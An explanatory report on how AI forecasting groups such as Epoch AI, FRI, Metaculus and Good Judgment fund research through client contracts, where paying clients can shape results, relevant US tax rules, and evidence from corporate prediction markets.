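# Paid research for AI companies, governments and investors as income for AI forecasting groups

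## What AI forecasting groups sell and where a client can influence the result

AI forecasting groups publish forecasts, trend data or measurements meant to show where artificial intelligence is heading. Most rely on grants and donations, but some also earn revenue by selling reports, data feeds or calls with analysts to governments, AI companies and investment funds. Paid work can support free public research, and it puts forecasters in touch with people who have to act on their figures. It also gives clients with a stake in the results a role in producing them.

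### The main groups

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on machine-learning models. According to its profile, *Making sense of AI*, it now keeps databases on models, chips and data centres, tests new models, forecasts the industry's growth and by default publishes all its research. Most of its money comes from grants and donations, but its *Funders* page also names AI companies, government bodies and investment firms as clients.

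The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks people for probabilities and studies how best to ask for them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock is its chief scientist. According to *About FRI*, its work covers nuclear risk and bioweapons as well as AI. Its main AI project is a monthly survey called LEAP. According to the institute's 2025 announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the panel includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with very accurate records in past forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public.

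Metaculus runs a forecasting website that has gathered about four million predictions. It sells organisations workshops, private copies of the platform, and the time of its most accurate users, whom it calls Pro Forecasters.

Unlike the other groups, Good Judgment Inc is a consulting firm. Tetlock co-founded it after a forecasting competition funded by the US intelligence community. Nearly 200 superforecasters now answer its clients' questions, according to its *Forecasting Services* page, and it covers other subjects besides technology.

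METR is a nonprofit that mostly tests what AI agents can do on a computer and whether their developers could lose control of them. It is included here because many forecasts start from its measurements. The best known is the length of the tasks that agents can complete. METR at first found that this length was doubling about every seven months, and in November 2026 it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

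### Seven kinds of income

These groups' funding arrangements differ in who picks the topic, who owns the result, and who may read it. The terms below are typical, but a contract can change any of them.

| Income | Who picks the topic | Who owns the result | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | The group | The group | Normally everyone |
| Grant | The group, within a purpose the funder has approved | Normally the group | Normally everyone |
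| Commissioned report | The client, or client and group together | Whichever side the contract names | The client, and the public if the contract allows |
| Retainer (a recurring fee for quick access to experts) | The client, one query at a time | Often the group | The client |
| Subscription | The group, sometimes on subscribers' suggestions | The group | Subscribers |
| Data licence | The group, when it builds the dataset | The group; the client gets a right of use | Licence holders, unless the data are also public |
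| Government contract | The agency | Agency or group, depending on the contract | Whoever the agency permits |

Core funding, which a group may spend as it sees fit, is close to a gift. A project grant is closer to an order, since the funder has agreed to one particular piece of work. The LEAP survey rests on a project grant. In *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,071,000 over two years to set up the panel. One of the funds at the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, also commissioned Metaculus to forecast the budgets of two American research agencies, and Metaculus published the results in September 2025. Since philanthropic money can pay for commissioned work, it is worth asking the three questions about each payment separately.

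Subscriptions seem to give each customer the least influence, because many customers read the same material. Good Judgment's subscription, FutureFirst, provides daily forecasts on more than 70 questions and a data feed that a client's software can read. But Good Judgment tells prospective clients in finance that users in their industry nominate questions. Subscribers therefore have some collective influence over what the forecasters work on, though no single subscriber decides it.

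Retainers are among the most private services. Epoch AI offers retainer clients an answer within 24 hours, according to *Work with our experts*, its list of paid services. Outsiders normally see neither the question nor the answer. Other work is partly private. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the group delivered short confidential reports to the British research agency ARIA and the foundation Sentinel Bio, and released the data it collected in the process.

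### One commission, from first call to renewal

Suppose an electricity company, Harrow Valley Power, wants to know how much power AI will need by 2030. Several developers hope to build data centres in its region, and it must decide whether to build new power plants. Harrow Valley is invented, but EPRI, a research organisation for the electricity industry, hired Epoch AI for a very similar job, which led to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). The report's figures give a good idea of how much a forecast can vary and still be honest.

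Harrow Valley can influence the result at six points: the choice of question, access to data, comments on drafts, wording, the timing of release, and the decision to buy again.

A client can influence the result as early as the first phone call, by choosing the question. (Epoch AI at one time sold a one-hour call with a senior analyst, including preparation.) "How much power will AI need?" could mean several things. One is the peak demand of the largest single training run, the long computation that produces a new model, which the EPRI paper puts at 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. Another is the capacity of all AI data centres in the United States, which the same paper expects could pass 50 gigawatts. A third is AI's share of yearly American electricity consumption, which the median expert on FRI's panel predicted would be 7% in 2030. A planner who wants to justify a new power station will find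 the peak more useful than yearly consumption. A planner worried about idle plant would ask how much of the load could move to another hour or another state. If the client doesn't ask that, the report probably won't answer it, and reviewers won't count the omission as an error, which makes the choice of question the hardest kind of influence to spot from outside.

Then the analysts need data. Harrow Valley holds the applications that developers have filed for grid connections, and a developer may file in several regions for a data centre it will build only once. The analysts would need names to remove the duplicates, but the company has promised its customers confidentiality, so its lawyers provide only totals. Nobody has done anything wrong, but the forecast now rests on a number that is too high by an unknown amount. Access also gives a group a reason to stay on good terms with whoever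 grants it, even when no one pays a fee. METR has taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but they give it free use of their models. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes, who founded METR, gave this as one example of why it is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

Some months later a draft goes to the company for comment. What a comment can do is easiest to see in the arithmetic that Epoch used for EPRI:

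growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in hardware efficiency × growth in training duration)

In the paper, training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, grows 4.2-fold a year. Hardware efficiency improves by 33 to 52% a year, so the same calculation needs less power. Training runs also get longer, by an assumed 10 to 20% a year, which spreads the work over more days and lowers peak power. At the midpoints of those ranges, the power needed grows about 2.6-fold a year. The trend line stood at 80 megawatts at the beginning of 2025, so the largest run would need roughly 9 gigawatts five years later.

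If one of Harrow Valley's engineers commented on the draft that training runs have lately been lengthening by 26% a year, and Epoch used that rate in the formula, the 2030 figure would drop below 6 gigawatts. Epoch chose a lower rate, 10 to 20%, because many runs already last more than 100 days and developers in a race don't want to wait longer. It also cautioned that duration and compute do not move independently, so changing one input alone is somewhat crude. Still, the 10 to 20% is a judgment, and a client can change the headline figure by more than a third by questioning it with a true fact, or keep the higher figure by not raising the issue.

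Client review, when a payer may read and comment on a draft, often improves the work. Epoch AI gave greater accuracy on energy demand as its reason for partnering with EPRI. But people check the numbers that surprise or inconvenience them, and the errors a client doesn't mention matter more than any single comment. If a draft contains one mistake that makes the forecast 2 gigawatts too high and another that makes it 2 gigawatts too low, the two cancel out. If the client finds only the second, the analysts rightly fix it, and the forecast becomes 2 gigawatts too high.

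A client can also influence the wording of a forecast, which for most readers is the forecast. The summary of the EPRI paper has the largest training runs "exceeding 4 GW" by 2030, while the body gives the full range of 4 to 16 gigawatts and warns that the upper part is harder to achieve. Epoch AI led with the range on its own website, in *Power demands of frontier AI training*. In the trade press, T&D World's *EPRI, Epoch AI Joint Report Forecasts Surging Power Demand* (2025) followed the summary and told readers to expect more than 4 gigawatts. These statements are compatible, and nothing suggests that EPRI pushed for the shorter one, which is arguably more careful because it commits only to the minimum. But someone who reads only the summary doesn't learn that the top of the range is four times the bottom.

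A forecasting group can misword a result even when no client is involved. FRI first wrote that the average expert on its panel gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick "rapid" as the best description, so the 23% was a guess about a vote rather than the probability of rapid progress. Outside readers noticed, and FRI corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*. In a commissioned report, a client who preferred the first version would have had no reason to point out the mistake.

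Harrow Valley's report is ready in January. The company files its spending plan with the state regulator in March, and it asks the group to delay publication until then so that its staff can study the findings. This reasonable-sounding request means that consumer groups opposing the plan prepare their case without the forecast. The company has more influence if the contract lets it choose which chapters are published. Such a contract permits selective release, the publication of only those findings that a client allows. For example, the group publishes the chapter on peak demand but not the one on how developers might spread one training run over several distant sites, and so need less power in any one place. The omission misleads the public even though everything published is sound.

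A year later, the company decides whether to buy an update. The analysts can anticipate that decision while writing, even if the company never mentions it. Epoch's director has said openly that paid partnerships subsidise the group's public work, so losing a client would also reduce funding for that work. The effect of these concerns on results is hard to measure, and analysts are probably poor judges of it in their own work. In a note on how it produced its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its need for good working relations with AI companies had affected some of its judgment calls.

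### Why nobody has to be dishonest

Clients can bias the published forecasts by choosing which groups to rehire, even if no analyst changes a number to please them. For example, three groups might forecast peak power demand in 2030 in good faith and arrive at 5, 9 and 15 gigawatts. Harrow Valley, a utility that earns a regulated return on whatever it builds, finds the 15-gigawatt report the most useful and hires that group again. If other companies in the same position do likewise, after a few rounds the high forecaster will have more staff and more reports in circulation than the other two. A rule against tampering with drafts would not catch this, because all three groups still believe every number they publish.

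A client that acts on a forecast, however, has a reason to want it to be right. A company that builds for 15 gigawatts and gets only 5 gigawatts of demand is left with idle plant. For some buyers this may be the strongest check, but it works only as far as the buyer bears the cost of the error. If the regulator lets Harrow Valley recover the money from its customers, a forecast that is too high costs the company very little. The same client could also commission two studies, one for planning and one to show the regulator, and have good reason to want accuracy only in the first.

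Other clients can apply pressure at different points. An AI company controls access to its unreleased models. A government agency can keep a finding confidential, while a fund may care less about a report's conclusions than about reading it before other investors do. Assessing any paid forecast therefore means finding out where the client can apply pressure and what limits that pressure. Contracts and internal rules provide some protection, but the group's independence also depends on whether it could afford to lose the client.

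## How much of a research budget contracts can cover

Whether a group could afford to lose a client depends on how much of its budget clients pay for. Published figures suggest that contracts bring in probably no more than about 15% of Epoch AI's income, and little or none of METR's or the Forecasting Research Institute's. Only METR's figure is close to exact, because groups that name their clients rarely publish what those clients paid.

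### Epoch AI's grants and clients

Epoch AI lists donations of $70,000 or more on its website. The list includes nine grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) since June 2022, which total about $47.8 million. Of that, $22.7 million came in October 2026 as general support. The other donors whose amounts Epoch gives contributed about $2.2 million in total, so Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 96% of the listed amount.

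The same page lists 13 clients and 17 engagements but gives no sums, and Epoch may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have three entries each. The other clients include xAI, the EU AI Office, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and two investment firms, Bridgewater and Sequoia.

Sentinel Bio, which has received confidential work from Epoch, is also listed as a donor. It gave Epoch $80,000 in 2024 and $85,000 in 2025 to track biological AI models. These payments may be the closest public indication of what a short Epoch commission costs.

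Epoch AI's annual fundraising total gives only a rough idea of its client income. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) reported raising $10.3 million from "donors and collaborators", spending $5 million, and doing 13 commissioned projects and consultations. The donations it dates to 2025 total $9.96 million, which leaves about $345,000 for all client fees, smaller gifts and a Schmidt Sciences grant of unstated size.

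That remainder looks too small. It averages less than $27,000 for each of 13 projects, in a year when Epoch delivered 50 research-level mathematics problems commissioned by OpenAI. Epoch may have counted some gifts in a different year. Three gifts, together worth $1.2 million, are dated January 2025, and if Epoch booked them in 2024, the remainder grows to about $1.5 million, or 15% of the money raised. It could be higher still if Epoch spread its large 2025 grant over several years.

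### What the tax filings add

Most US charities file a yearly return called Form 990, which separates gifts from "program service revenue", the fees earned from work that serves the charity's purpose. These returns are hard to use for Epoch because, until early 2025, it had no independent legal existence for most purposes and operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that holds a project's money and employs its staff. Its sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that also works on animal welfare and global health.

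Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025) shows $1.9 million in fees for 2024, mostly from other nonprofits buying research, but doesn't separate Epoch's share. Rethink Priorities' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) divides the fees among four lines of work, one of which covers all the sponsored projects, including Epoch and the AI safety group Apollo Research. The largest of the four amounts is $960,504, so Epoch can't have earned more than that through Rethink Priorities, and probably earned less.

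Epoch's new legal entity also earned $100,000 in fees and received $80,010 in gifts in 2024, according to Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, a summary of its first return. Adding the two ceilings on fees gives at most $1.06 million. Epoch's published growth rates imply that it raised about $7.4 million in 2024 and spent about $2.9 million, so fees were at most 14% of the money raised and equal to at most 36% of spending. This estimate might miss advances from clients in 2024, because Rethink Priorities records a fee only when the work is complete.

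The returns of the other two groups are easier to interpret, and neither shows any income from fees. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's 2024 return, lists 99.7% of revenue as contributions and the rest as investment income. Intellispect's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives the same breakdown for FRI in 2023.

| Group and year | Total revenue | Fees | Earned share |
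|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | $20.6 million | $1.9 million | 9% |
| Epoch AI, 2024 (estimate) | $7.4 million | at most $1.06 million | at most 14% |
| METR, 2024 | $13.6 million | none | 0% |
| FRI, 2023 | $235,026 | none | 0% |

FRI's tiny revenue in 2023 shows why one year's figures can mislead. Grantable's *Forecasting Research Institute* puts its revenue at $5.4 million in 2022, when it spent $320, and at $3.1 million in 2024. In 2023, FRI spent money it had booked earlier. Open Philanthropy later recommended two grants totalling $10.08 million over three years, an average of $3.4 million a year, which is more than the $2.3 million FRI spent in 2024. An institute with that kind of backing doesn't need clients to stay open, although the 2024 figures don't show whether FRI had any.

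METR says it now gets "a small part" of its income from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems, but it doesn't publish the amount. The EU AI Act Newsletter described a €9.08 million tender by the same office, split into six lots, and *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* puts the budget for the lot on loss of control at €1.8 million. METR's contract may or may not be part of that tender. Even if METR had won the whole lot and received the money within a single year, it would have covered only about a quarter of what METR spent in 2024.

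### Why turnover overstates what contracts pay for

Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that its donors don't subsidise its clients, some of which are among the richest companies in the world. It reinvests any profit, mainly in public research.

Only the profit from a contract can pay for other research. If a client pays Epoch $100,000 for a report and Epoch spends $70,000 on analysts to write it, $30,000 is left for other work. The $70,000 counts as revenue and makes Epoch look less reliant on donors, but it pays only for the client's report. Suppose Epoch did 13 such projects in a year. They would bring in $1.3 million, equal to 26% of its 2025 spending, but would leave $390,000, or about 8%, for public research. That would support one or two people at Epoch's average spending per employee that year.

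The possible margin depends on what consultants charge, and British procurement records give some idea of their fees. Contracts Finder (2025), the UK government's register of contracts, lists a £204,000 contract between the science department and McKinsey for a model of the supply of and demand for computing power, lasting less than two months. A later notice (Contracts Finder, 2025) lists a £214,422.50 contract with London Economics for a study of the benefits of investing in AI computing, lasting under four months. Both jobs are similar to Epoch's work and cost about $250,000 to $290,000 each at the exchange rates of the time.

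A small nonprofit may not be able to charge that much. Find a Tender, another British register, lists an October 2025 contract for £63,542.92 (about $85,000) between the same department and SaferAI, a French group that works on AI risk. The notice isn't enough for a fair comparison, since SaferAI's work may have been much smaller.

Epoch spent $5 million in 2025 with 21 full-time staff, or roughly $240,000 per person, including overheads and outside contractors. This average is crude because some of the money went to things like writing mathematics problems. At that rate, three months of one person's time would cost about $60,000. If a job needs two people for three months, Epoch would keep about half of a $250,000 fee but lose money on an $85,000 one. If the job needs only one person for three months, Epoch would keep about 30% of the $85,000.

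Such calculations usually go wrong on overheads. At Rethink Priorities in 2024, management and fundraising cost 28 cents for every dollar spent on programs. If the $70,000 in the earlier example covers only the analysts, and overheads are added at the same rate, the remaining $30,000 falls to about $10,000. Some of those overheads would exist without the client, so the true figure is probably between $10,000 and $30,000.

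The margin arguably also understates the value of paid work. When a client pays for a public report that the group would have wanted to write anyway, the whole fee supports public research. Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch's *AI in 2030*, which extrapolated trends in computing, power and data to the end of the decade, and Epoch published it. DeepMind also paid for a paper on how to compare models evaluated on different tests. That work helped Epoch launch its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score and is now among its best-known products.

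The argument is weaker for a confidential consultation, and it depends on what the staff would otherwise be doing. If a client's question is only the group's second choice, an analyst who spends three months on it has three months less for the first choice. Fees can pay for another analyst, but hiring a good one takes time, and contracts usually have deadlines.

### What it would take to replace one grant

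A hypothetical calculation shows how many contracts it would take to replace Epoch's $22.7 million grant of October 2026. Epoch doesn't publish how many years the grant covers, but if it covered two, it would provide about $11.4 million a year. If each project brought in $100,000 at a margin of 30%, it would contribute $30,000. Replacing the grant would then take about 380 projects a year, compared with the 13 Epoch counted in 2025.

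The number changes a great deal with price and margin:

| Price of a project | 10% margin | 30% margin | 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2,273 | 758 | 455 |
| $100,000 | 1,137 | 379 | 227 |
| $250,000 | 455 | 152 | 91 |
| $1,000,000 | 114 | 38 | 23 |

If the grant turned out to cover three years, every figure in the table would fall by a third, and the 380 would become about 250.

Charging more per project reduces the number of projects Epoch would need, but not the total sales. At a 30% margin, it would need about $38 million in sales a year, whether from 38 projects at $1 million each or 380 smaller ones. About $27 million of that would go to doing the clients' work, leaving $11 million for public research. Only a better margin lowers the sales needed. The figure is $23 million at a 50% margin and $114 million at 10%.

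Staffing is a problem too. Epoch has offered potential funders a choice of three-month investigations, similar in scope to its report on power demand for EPRI. If each of the 380 projects took one analyst three months, finishing them in a year would require 95 analysts who did nothing else. The group would then be mainly a consulting firm, and the people running the consulting work would presumably want a say in how much other research it did.

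This is the extreme case, and nobody at Epoch has proposed it. At the top of the range, five projects a year at $250,000 each with a 50% margin would leave $625,000, enough to pay two or three people to work on questions that no client or foundation had chosen. That money could matter more than its share of the budget suggests to a group whose donors mostly fund particular projects. Epoch has less to gain because it gets most of its grants as general support.

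Each report for a single client takes the same amount of work, but a group can sell one dataset to more subscribers at little extra cost. The profit margin on subscriptions can therefore rise with sales, if enough people want the data and the group is willing to put some of it behind a paywall.

### US tax rules on research fees

American charities can sell research, and as of 2025, whether they owe tax on the profit depends mainly on what the work is for. A charity pays no income tax on fees from activities substantially related to its charitable purpose. If it regularly carries on an unrelated business, it pays unrelated business income tax on the profit, at the corporate rate of 21% for most charities.

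Under the explicit terms of section 513 of the code, spending the profit on a good cause doesn't make a business related to the group's purpose. Epoch's policy of using profits for public research would so not be enough to protect a fee from tax. The paid work itself has to advance the group's purpose, for example by informing the public or helping a government understand AI.

Research has some further protection under section 512, which excludes certain income from the tax even when the work is unrelated:

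- Any charity can exclude income from research for the US government, its agencies, or a state or local government. The exclusion doesn't extend to foreign governments, so METR's European contract and Epoch's British one would need a different justification.
- An organisation that operates primarily to carry on fundamental research, and makes the results freely available to the general public, can exclude income from research for anyone, including a company.

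The second exclusion depends on what the organisation mainly does. One confidential report for a hedge fund wouldn't disqualify it, but a group that kept most of its findings private would have trouble claiming the exclusion. The word "fundamental" is also hard to apply. Under Treasury regulations, research done primarily for commercial or industrial application isn't fundamental, and routine product testing doesn't count as research at all. There is a reasonable case that a public study of how AI training scales is fundamental. The case is weaker for testing a company's new model before launch, although a charity founded to measure AI could still argue that such tests serve its purpose directly.

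In practice the tax seems to have cost these groups little. Neither Rethink Priorities nor Epoch's new entity reported any unrelated business income for 2024. If Epoch did owe the tax on every project in the illustration, the $30,000 margin would fall to $23,700 and it would need 480 projects instead of 380. A 10% margin would raise the number of projects far more than the tax would.

A charity must also show broad public support, or it becomes a private foundation, which faces tighter restrictions and is harder for other foundations to fund. Under one of the two main tests, in section 509(a)(2), more than a third of a charity's support must come from the public, normally measured over five years. Fees for work that serves the charity's purpose can count towards that third, but only up to $5,000 per payer or 1% of the charity's support for the year, whichever is greater. The full fees still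 count in its total support.

On its first return, Epoch had to leave $95,000 of its $100,000 in fees out of its public support, according to Siviq's copy of the calculation. The rule gives exactly this figure if all the fees came from one client. Because of the gifts, public support was still 47% of the total, and new charities don't have to meet the one-third requirement in their first five years.

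The limit is higher for a larger group. With $10 million in yearly support, it is $100,000 per payer, so fees from ten clients paying $100,000 each would count in full, but only a tenth of a single client's $1 million fee would count. This gives a group a tax reason to avoid depending on one payer, separate from any concern about what that payer might want it to write.

The same test generally excludes gifts from a charity's largest private donors, so a group that relies on one foundation may prefer the alternative in section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi). That test counts gifts from most donors as public support only up to 2% of total support per donor, but it counts gifts from governments and other publicly supported charities in full. It excludes fees for purpose-related work from both public and total support, and an organisation that relies almost entirely on such fees can't use it.

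## Companies that sell forecasts, and the dispute over weak demand

Epoch AI, METR and FRI get most of their funding from grants, but a few organisations sell forecasts. These sellers' experience isn't very encouraging for a group that hopes to replace grants with fees. Several large companies have tried forecasting, found it more accurate than their own experts, and then stopped using it. Forecasters disagree about why, and in 2026 this led to a public argument over whether philanthropists should keep paying for forecasts.

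### How Good Judgment serves a client

Say a cloud company wants to know whether US export rules will stop it from renting out AI chips in Malaysia. Good Judgment's question team turns this into a question with a date and a clear test, such as "Will the US require a licence for this chip in Malaysia before 1 July 2027?" According to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?*, the firm puts the question to its superforecasters on an internal platform, where they work in teams, give a first answer within days and revise their probabilities when news comes in. An algorithm combines their forecasts into one figure, which the client can follow daily on a dashboard. The client can also get periodic reports summarising the forecasters' reasoning.

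The firm's algorithm is a trade secret. In their book *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner described how the original research team combined forecasts. The team gave more weight to people with better records, then moved the combined forecast further from 50%, so that 70% might become 85%. The idea is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and would be more confident after seeing all of it. Clients of today's firm can't inspect its equivalent adjustment, but with enough questions they can check how often events rated at 85% happen.

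Good Judgment also lets FutureFirst subscribers order custom questions, which give them more say over what is forecast than the subscription alone does. The answers presumably stay private. The company offers a free trial of the subscription but advertises no price.

Good Judgment also sells training, through an online course and workshops that last from two hours to a full day. The client's employees then make their own forecasts, so Good Judgment reaches no conclusion that the client might want to change. Training is probably the safest kind of income for a group that also publishes forecasts, although it takes up time that staff could spend on research.

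Metaculus sells a similar range, but relies more on its software:

| Service | Who makes the forecasts | Who normally sees them |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment: FutureFirst | Superforecasters | Subscribers |
| Good Judgment: custom question | Superforecasters | The client |
| Good Judgment: public challenge | Over 100,000 registered users | Everyone |
| Good Judgment: private platform | The client's staff | The client |
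| Metaculus: private platform | The client's staff, with Pro Forecasters if wanted | The client |
| Metaculus: Pro Forecasters on the public site | Pro Forecasters | Everyone |
| Metaculus: workshop | Experts and people the client invites | Those present |

Good Judgment gives no figure for how much of its work concerns AI.

### Metaculus and three smaller firms

On a client's private copy of the Metaculus website, the client's employees answer the questions and the software combines their answers. If the employees lack the knowledge or time, Metaculus can bring in Pro Forecasters, who explain their probabilities in writing. In a workshop, Metaculus staff run a similar exercise in a single session and look for points on which the participants disagree.

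Some of this work is published. For a February 2025 report with Our World in Data, Metaculus's Pro Forecasters predicted 30 measures of human progress, some of them a century ahead. Other work is confidential from the start. Gaia Dempsey, then chief executive, wrote in a review of 2022 that Metaculus had built private forecasting spaces that year to support projects with partners. It had also recruited more than 30 Pro Forecasters and set up a process for checking information that could be dangerous to publish.

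In the same year, Metaculus became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh public goals named in its charter alongside profit. It committed to helping the forecasting community grow, informing the decisions of organisations that serve the public good, and giving the public more access to forecasts that matter to it. It also promised to report on these goals every year. The goals do not rule out confidential work, and a private forecast for a health agency would arguably count towards the second. Metaculus still relied on donors after the change. Shortly beforehand, it had secured a $5.5 million core grant from Open Philanthropy, and it doubled its staff over the year.

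In 2022 Metaculus chose AI as one of its four main subjects, along with biosecurity, nuclear security and climate change, and began hiring a dedicated AI team. This shows that AI was a priority for Metaculus, but it is little evidence of what clients pay for.

The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting sells something closer to a briefing. According to Michael Story's *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, the centre picks one large topic, such as whether Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. A panel of forecasters with good records then chooses the smaller questions, including what would probably follow if Russia did, and writes comments on each. This gives the panel more freedom than a client's list of questions would.

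In a comment on Marcus Abramovitch's *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), a representative of the centre said that most of its earnings had come from client projects. The representative added that the centre had worked with leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team. When another reader wondered whether helping AI companies did more harm than good, the representative couldn't go into specifics.

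The French company Hypermind runs forecasting contests with prize money. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned it to forecast how quickly AI models would improve on several tests, and he published the forecasts. The American firm Cultivate Labs helps organisations collect forecasts from their own employees. Its founder previously started Inkling Markets, whose software Ford and Koch Industries used. The share of these three firms' work that concerns AI also seems not to be public.

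### Would organisations pay for a useful forecast?

Many companies depend on guesses about demand, prices and regulation. One side of the dispute argues that if forecasters could improve those guesses, companies would pay them what they already pay management consultants. Most don't, so this side concludes that the forecasts probably aren't much use to them. A staff member of the charity Founders Pledge, who is also a superforecaster, argued similarly in a comment on Abramovitch's post that if forecasting skill were so valuable in finance, good forecasters would earn a lot more than they do.

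Upstart, an AI lending company, was considering an internal prediction market, where employees bet on future events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. In *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021), all forecasters themselves, advised the company against a market except for limited uses. They argued that dozens of well-known companies had tried such markets, and that if one had found a large advantage, its employees would have taken the idea to their next jobs and everyone would already be using it.

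They also pointed out that a forecast is worth only as much as the decisions it improves. For example, a company about to launch a product might lose $1 million if it goes ahead and misses the date, or $200,000 if it postpones now. Its managers put the chance of a miss at 10%, for an expected loss of $100,000, so they go ahead. If forecasters give a more accurate estimate of 15%, the expected loss rises to $150,000, which is still less than the cost of postponing, so the decision stays the same.

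If the forecasters say 40%, the expected loss is $400,000 and postponing saves $200,000 on average. If, before ordering the forecast, the company sees a one-in-four chance that they will say 40% and otherwise expects them to report almost no risk, it should pay at most about $50,000. A company can therefore have good reason to turn down an accurate forecast, and small gains in accuracy will rarely be worth much to it. The Founders Pledge staff member knew of no important institution that could make good use of the difference between 63% and 65%.

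The other side replies that the person who decides whether to buy the forecast often isn't the one who gains from it. The $200,000 in the example goes to the company's owners. The executive who promised the launch date gets a small part of it at best, and may end up worse off because the forecast shows colleagues that the promise was a poor one.

This explains why executives might not buy forecasts, but owners have every reason to want the truth, and they could insist on buying them. In a company with thousands of shareholders, though, owners know mostly what executives tell them. The problem is probably smaller where a few owners watch the company closely.

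Published forecasts can also be hard to fund even when they are worth more than they cost. If 2,000 organisations each gained $100 from a forecast of AI's electricity use, it would be worth $200,000 in total, but none of them would pay $50,000 to have it made. Economists would call such a forecast a public good, because anyone can use it without paying and without leaving less for others. Markets usually supply too little of such goods, which is a good reason not to judge Epoch's free databases or FRI's surveys by their sales. This argument doesn't apply to private forecasts, because a client who orders one can keep the benefit.

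Some public bodies would use forecasts but have no authority to buy them. A researcher on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, said in the thread that philanthropic money makes sense in such cases.

People do spend a lot on forecasts when they can bet on them. In *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (Asterisk, 2026), Dan Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, looked at roughly 194,000 markets on the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket and judged that 6,797 might be useful to someone other than the bettors. About 90% of the money on Kalshi went on sports. Markets on AI had drawn about $25 million, but he thought their quality was too low to guide any decision. For instance, Kalshi runs weekly bets on which AI model is best and settles them using user votes on a website.

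Bettors spend money on whatever they enjoy betting on, so the amount they spend is a poor measure of how useful the forecasts are. But Metaculus is a difficult case for the public-goods argument. For more than ten years it has published free, well-calibrated forecasts, meaning that events it rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time. Even so, Schwarz saw "minimal institutional impact". He now runs a company that sells AI forecasting, which gives him a reason to fault the older methods, but he had also spent years trying to make them work. If organisations ignore good forecasts that are free, price can't be the main obstacle to their use.

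### What happened at Google, Ford and Koch

Prediction markets inside companies allow a better test, because researchers can compare the markets' forecasts with those of the companies' own experts. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013), Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied three of the largest. Google let all its employees bet on whether it would meet its quarterly goals. Ford asked selected staff about weekly car sales and which new features would appeal to customers. Koch, a privately owned maker of fuels and materials, invited 58 people to bet mostly on outside events such as elections, economic figures and the price of spandex in China.

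All three markets beat the experts. Their average squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 26% lower than the experts' at Ford, 27% lower at Google, and 8 or 9% lower at Koch, depending on the type of question. The comparison was toughest at Ford, which employed people to forecast sales. At Google and Koch, the "expert forecast" was a set of ranges or thresholds that a knowledgeable employee had picked when setting up the bet, perhaps without much effort.

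The 26% drop in squared error at Ford means that a typical miss shrank by only about 14%, because squaring exaggerates differences. If the expert was usually wrong by 1,000 cars, the market was wrong by about 860. There were only 78 forecasts to compare, and a gap that wide would appear by luck about one time in ten. Yagudin and colleagues suspected that improvements of this size are real but too small for managers to notice, so companies give up after a trial. Forecasting software has also improved since the Ford comparison, so the experts then were easier to beat than today's would be.

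Google employees overrated the chance that projects would finish on time by about 24 percentage points, after adjustment for other errors in the prices. People working on a project, and their friends, were especially likely to bet on good outcomes. Other well-informed employees bet against them, and the bias had almost disappeared by the end of the period studied.

Markets sometimes changed what managers did. In IT Business' *Google searches for way to improve business decisions*, Cowgill, who had helped start Google's market, recalled a manager who saw employees betting that a project would miss its deadline, investigated and found technical problems. A Google executive told a company meeting that betting on a hiring goal, which the company had missed for six quarters, had been "extremely harsh". Management changed its plans and met the goal that quarter.

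Ford reported that it had dropped a bicycle carrier and a built-in vacuum cleaner because of its employees' bets. These bets were the least accurate that Cowgill and Zitzewitz examined. Employees gave features with lukewarm support a fair chance of passing a test with customers, and those features seem never to have passed. A feature that employees clearly disliked was probably safe to drop, so Ford may well have been right. But its managers acted on the least accurate forecasts in the study, which suggests that something other than accuracy persuaded them.

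The embarrassment theory gets its strongest support from four companies that Cowgill and Zitzewitz couldn't name. In each, senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it had predicted trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known disaster. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also suggest innocent explanations. Managers may already have known about the trouble and seen no point in discouraging employees, who may work harder when they are optimistic.

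Listed companies also have a legal reason for caution. A bet on a coming takeover can reveal facts that would move the share price. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, said in an interview quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that anyone who looked at such a market would become an insider. Google therefore let its employees bet on almost everything except the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. Executives might have paid the most for forecasts of those goals.

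Google's first prediction market stopped after its main supporters left the company. Hewlett-Packard ran its market with academics from Caltech and seems to have stopped using it when the collaboration ended. In 2020 Google employees started a second market, which collected more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 people in about a year. Its most popular use was predicting when everyone would have to return to the office. The employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no sign that executives took much notice of the market.

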